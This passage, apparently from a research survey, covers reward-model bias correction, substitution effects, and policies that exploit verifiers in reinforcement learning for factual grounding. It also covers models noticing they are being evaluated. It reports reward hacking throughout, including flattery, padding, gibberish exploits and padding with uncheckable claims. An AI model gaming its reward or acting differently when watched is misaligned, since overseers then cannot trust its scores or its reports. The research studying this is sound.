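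A model may also be more careful when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being evaluated, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded.

A model's rank in independent tests can depend heavily on what is measured. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the factual-recall part of the AA-Omniscience benchmark but 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined or admitted ignorance.

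## What can get worse when one fault is penalised

A reward model's scores usually depend on several surface features, such as an answer's length, confidence and formatting. These features tend to occur together, so when a developer stops the reward from favouring one of them, the policy may exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) names this effect and studies it for length. None of the paper's training runs compared an answer with a source, but a reward that penalises unsupported claims also corrects one fault and ignores others, so the paper's test is worth applying to it.

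### Subtracting one feature from a reward

Suppose a reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $\tilde R(x,y)$. Lamparth and colleagues choose a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$. On a fixed set of answers, they estimate how much the score changes with each feature when the others stay the same. This estimate, $g_i$, is the reward's reliance on feature $i$. The canonical correction subtracts that feature's contribution:

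$$\tilde R'(x,y) = \tilde R(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

For example, if 100 extra tokens add 0.5 to the score, the correction subtracts 0.5 per 100 tokens. On the same fixed set, the corrected reward no longer depends on length and depends on every other feature exactly as before. Training then moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the set, and the features may be correlated differently in these new answers.

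To classify the result, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They ask whether true quality changed and whether any other unwanted feature moved:

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
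| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The same method of correction can land in different cells depending on which answers the developer used to estimate the reliance.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general instructions, using Skywork-Reward-V2, an openly available reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for a total of twelve runs of 600 steps each.

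They then asked each model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state how likely its answer was to be right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to check general ability.

| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
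| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. At $\lambda = 8$ all the changes on TriviaQA were significant, but results varied a lot between seeds, and the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. At $\lambda = 4$ the changes were at or near the threshold for significance.

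The proposed explanation is that a length penalty discourages caveats because they take up words, while reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The part about confidence has weaker support. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, but 15 of those points came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the reward favoured confidence more strongly in the trained policy's answers. They also didn't count refusals, which would presumably lower TriviaQA accuracy too.

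Lamparth and colleagues cite another group's audit of the same reward model, which found that it favoured hallucinated supporting details and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official, both of which a stronger judge disfavoured. Optimisation pressure could therefore have shifted towards unsupported detail as well as confidence, but the experiment didn't measure unsupported detail.

The effect may not carry over directly to grounding. A length penalty penalises every word, including caveats, while a support check penalises only unsupported claims. Adding "probably" to "in the 1880s" does not make the claim more likely to fail such a check.

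### Why a fixed test set can't show the difference

Developers usually test a corrected reward model by having it rank a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it.

Their proof uses a reward that adds up length, a second unwanted feature (here, confidence) and true quality. The correction removes length. The test set, the reward and the correction never change, so every test score is the same. Only the model that training starts from changes, and with it the way the three features go together in that model's answers. Here are the four cases with $\beta = 1$:

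| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

For example, if a model's longer answers tend to be better, the original reward improves quality partly by encouraging length, and correcting for length removes that improvement. This loss can't be detected from the test set, which has no information about how the starting model writes.

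The definition counts any change in another unwanted feature, even an improvement such as the fall in confidence in this proof. If the correlation were −0.5, as it might be for a model that hedges more in its longer answers, confidence would rise by 0.5.

The remedy is to train one policy with the correction and one without, then compare the answers they generate on true quality and on each of the other features. The researchers prove that this is enough to tell the outcomes apart. But the comparison requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which grounding research lacks, and it can rule out substitution only among the measured features.

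A second experiment shows the same gap in a published length correction. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. The correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all the answers were pooled. But a reward model has to choose among answers to a single prompt, and there the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With one reward model, the accuracy of the chosen answers to maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

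Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough to show that its correction succeeded. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, though the evidence for two of the five comes from the experiment just described. Twelve reported better quality but didn't track a stated list of other features. The other thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained policy's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers.

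### Judging a policy with a verifier it didn't train on

A policy trained on a grounding reward can exploit the verifier's mistakes as well as the faults the verifier ignores. A second verifier not used in training can detect this. In the most detailed study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to satisfy lists of criteria for medical and science questions. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others.

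Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met. They then calculated the share of these, by rubric weight, that three stronger models all rejected.

| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

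The policy trained with the weaker verifier kept earning higher rewards after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36%, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, a rubric might ask for Edith Marrack's medal and the number of sailors she saved, and the verifier would accept an answer that gave only the medal. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted an answer that gave a related idea or was merely on the right topic. The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

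A stronger verifier also didn't prevent a loss of accuracy. In the medical run that used it, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria for including something, and less than 9% to criteria for avoiding something.

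This comes close to directly showing substitution in factual writing. The reward penalised omissions, and the policy left out less but made more errors. Each setting had only one training run, and language models judged factual correctness. Ryu and colleagues found that the harm was avoidable. Their reward also requires each sentence to be necessary and correct, and the resulting policy did better on criteria for both what to include and what to avoid. On HealthBench, it beat the untrained model 74.1% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a policy rewarded for coverage.

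Policies exploit verifiers in other fields too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a policy on maths problems and used GPT-4o as an independent check. With one small verifier trained for the task, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 steps. Most of the exploits were single characters, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists subtler exploits in open-ended writing, including flattery, self-praise and padding, and offers a testbed with biases planted in the verifier.

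A verifier's own records can't show whether correctness is falling while acceptance rises. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), if a verifier accepts a share $p$ of answers, and a share $q$ of those are wrong, then the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct is $p(1-q)$. The training record contains $p$ but not $q$. In the paper's experiment, acceptance rose in both cases tested, but correctness fell when half the accepted answers were wrong at the start and rose when only a tenth were. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) can measure correctness because it uses a task, applying rules written as code, for which a program can compute the exact reward. No such exact verifier exists for a biography. The paper trains a 4-billion-parameter policy on deliberately damaged verifiers while the exact one scores every answer.

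For their final tests, factuality researchers have mostly changed the language model inside the verifier but kept the verifier's procedure. Amatya and colleagues made a more revealing comparison by scoring the answers from all five methods with every method's reward. Only two of the five rewards gave the highest scores to the policy trained on them, and one of those did so only because the other policies' answers failed its format check. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME. The rewards evidently measure different things, so a gain on one is weak evidence of a gain on another.

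### What grounding rewards leave unpenalised

The table below applies the same test to grounding rewards. "Observed" means that a study measured the fault getting worse after this kind of training. "Predicted" means that a policy can raise its reward under the formula by committing the fault, but none of the studies described so far measured the fault separately. "Untested" means that the fault does not affect the reward and none of those studies measured it.

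| Fault | Rewards that leave it unpenalised | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that nobody can check | VeriScore rewards, which skip them, and the binary reward | Predicted |
| Claims on which the sources are silent | The binary reward and, for reasoning steps, FSPO | Predicted |
| Omissions | Rewards for precision alone, the binary reward and FACT-ONLY | Observed |
| Misleading framing | Rewards that check claims or citations for support | Untested |
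| Opinion | DR Tulu's and DeepRubric's citation rewards, which give it full marks | Predicted |
| Poor sources | Rewards that test only for support | Predicted |
| Faults on prompts unlike the training set | All of them | Observed |

**Claims that nobody can check.** The biography of Edith Marrack had six claims, four of them supported, so the precision term $F/(T+1)$ was 4/7, or 0.57. Suppose the policy replaces the false claim about six sailors with "her courage passed into local memory", which the extractor skips because no search could settle it. The term rises to 4/6, or 0.67. Deleting the claim would have raised it by the same amount, so the formula allows this padding but doesn't reward it more than deletion. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a related incentive outside factual writing. Its reward gives credit for declaring, without proof, that a statement is derivable or a program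 is correct, even if the declaration is false.

Under the binary reward, a policy could gain by replacing invented claims that the documents contradict with invented claims that no document mentions. Unsupported claims fell sharply in Chen and colleagues' biographies, which suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale, although claims that no document mentions may make up a larger share of the unsupported claims that remain.

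The evidence is clearest for omissions. Both models trained with the FACT-ONLY reward in *From Refuse to Richness* left out much more of what a good answer should contain. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Wu and colleagues that used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving relevance more weight shortened the answers and lowered the other two scores. Those scores came from the reward models used in training, so they are weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

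**Framing.** If the newspaper report on Marrack's rescue also said that the ship struck the rocks because she had let the lamp go out, a biography that mentioned only the medal would mislead readers but still pass every check of its claims and citations. Nakano and colleagues warned that training on people's comparisons could encourage this kind of selective quotation. There is no obvious reason for automatic checks to make misleading framing more common, but they do nothing to stop it.

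Adding opinions that need no source can raise DR Tulu's citation reward. In the earlier example, four sentences about Carrow Head and Marrack scored 0.70. Adding another such opinion raises the average claim score from 0.5 to 0.6 and the reward to 0.76. However, citations are only one part of the full reward, and the rubrics may penalise padding.

A reward for supported claims gives the same credit for citing an unreliable page as for citing a good one, so a policy that can't find good evidence can increase its reward by citing bad evidence. Consistent with this, GopherCite gave a smaller share of true answers on TruthfulQA than the model it was built from. But GopherCite also had to quote web pages, which the original model did not, so the reward may not be the cause.

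**Performance can get worse on prompts unlike the training set.** The FACT-ONLY reward hurt creative writing, and KnowRL, which trains on short questions, made biographies less precise. When Amatya and colleagues applied KnowRL's reward to open-ended prompts, most of the reward stopped working. The model never produced the expected format, and the factual check needs titles to look up Wikipedia pages, which those prompts don't supply.

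The reward does not always cause such losses. The large drops on TruthfulQA with the three-part reward and with FAITH were already present after the initial fine-tuning. With the three-part reward, reinforcement learning then corrected 38 wrong answers and made 42 right answers wrong. The drops for both methods remained when a second judge regraded the answers, although that judge changed up to a third of the labels.
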